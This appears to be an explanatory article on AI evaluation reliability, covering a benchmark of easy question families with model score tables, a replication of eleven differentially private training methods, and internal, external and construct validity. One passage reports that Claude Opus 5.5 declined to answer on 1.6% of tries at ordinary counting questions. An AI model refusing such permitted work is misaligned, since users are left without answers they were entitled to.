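The newest large test of this kind for language models, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), uses close variants of each question instead of rebuilding an old benchmark. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change details such as names or layout, and may change the answer, but should require the same skill.

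Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often on all 16 tries at a family of questions, four per question.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
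| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models, shown in the first five rows, averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Requiring all 16 answers to be right lowers any score, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try, and with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

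Rerunning the same question can reveal only the second kind of error, but the variants revealed many errors of the first kind. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually erred on only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. A benchmark with one question per family could easily have missed the weakness.

Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the variants used the same logic, but this one was clearly harder for models. Changing a question can change its difficulty, so a failure on the new version does not show that the model's success on the original was luck.

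The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had answered correctly. Most of the models tested came out after the researchers had chosen the questions, which reduces the problem but does not make the questions typical.

The study also does not show that people would be more consistent. Individual people, working without a calculator, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not try the variants or repeat any questions. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time.

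### Eleven methods under old and new conditions

New questions are not enough to test a claim about a training method, because the method might work only with the data and models its inventors used. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) tested this possibility for 11 methods of training image models on private data.

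Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a trained model. At a common setting, adding or removing a record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a very small allowance. The usual training method enforces this limit by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. The noise makes models less accurate, and each of the 11 papers claimed that its method reduced this loss of accuracy.

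Under the original conditions, Bao and Bindschaedler obtained results consistent with the published ones for all 11. When they used other datasets or model types, only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement.

The other four methods may still work where their inventors tested them, but papers in this group had weaknesses such as testing on few tasks or reporting a single run. The noise makes results vary, so one lucky run can look like a new record. Private training can take 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, which discourages researchers from repeating runs. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend comparing each method with its baseline over several paired runs.

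### A higher score, greater ability and better results in use

Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions in a benchmark of arithmetic word problems and model B answers 74%. A school wants to use one of them to help pupils with homework. People might draw three conclusions from the scores, and testing each one requires a different repeat study.

| Claim | Repeat study | What could still be wrong |
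|---|---|---|
| A scores higher on this test | ask the same questions again under the same settings | contamination, or questions that happen to suit A |
| A is better at arithmetic word problems | write new questions by the same recipe, then test the skill in other ways | A may explain its answers badly |
| Pupils learn more with A | randomly assign pupils to A or B and test them later | the result may differ in other schools |

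Machine learning researchers borrowed the terms for these problems from the social sciences. In 2021, Thomas Liao and colleagues divided the failures of machine learning evaluations into failures of internal validity, which are faults within one task, such as unfair comparisons or overuse of a test set, and failures of external validity, where progress on one task doesn't carry over to others. Neither group covers whether the benchmark measures the ability in its name, which is a separate question about the second claim in the table.

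New questions in the same format cannot show whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which is a question of construct validity. In the counting questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, a model that miscounts keys bunched on a ring may be bad at counting, or it may fail to see a key partly behind another. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to classify the errors and traced 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. A changed-protocol replication could describe the keys in words or spread them out in the picture. If the errors disappeared, the original questions would have been measuring sight more than counting.

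The scoring rule also affects what a test measures. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of its tries, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its score on all 16 tries from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal should count as a failure when the claim is about how often users get a correct answer, but it is not evidence either way about whether the model can count mugs.

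A test of the third claim has to use people and conditions similar to those the model will be used with. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not work as well on images from another, because the hospitals produced images slightly differently. Testing the models on more images from the first hospital would not have revealed this problem.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, point out that an AI model for healthcare can be valuable even if it works only for some patients. A hospital can therefore test a model on its own recent patients, none of whom were in the training data, and then run a trial to see whether doctors make better decisions with it. It does not need proof that the model works everywhere. If several hospitals have already run such trials, a prediction interval would show how much the benefit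 might differ at the next hospital.
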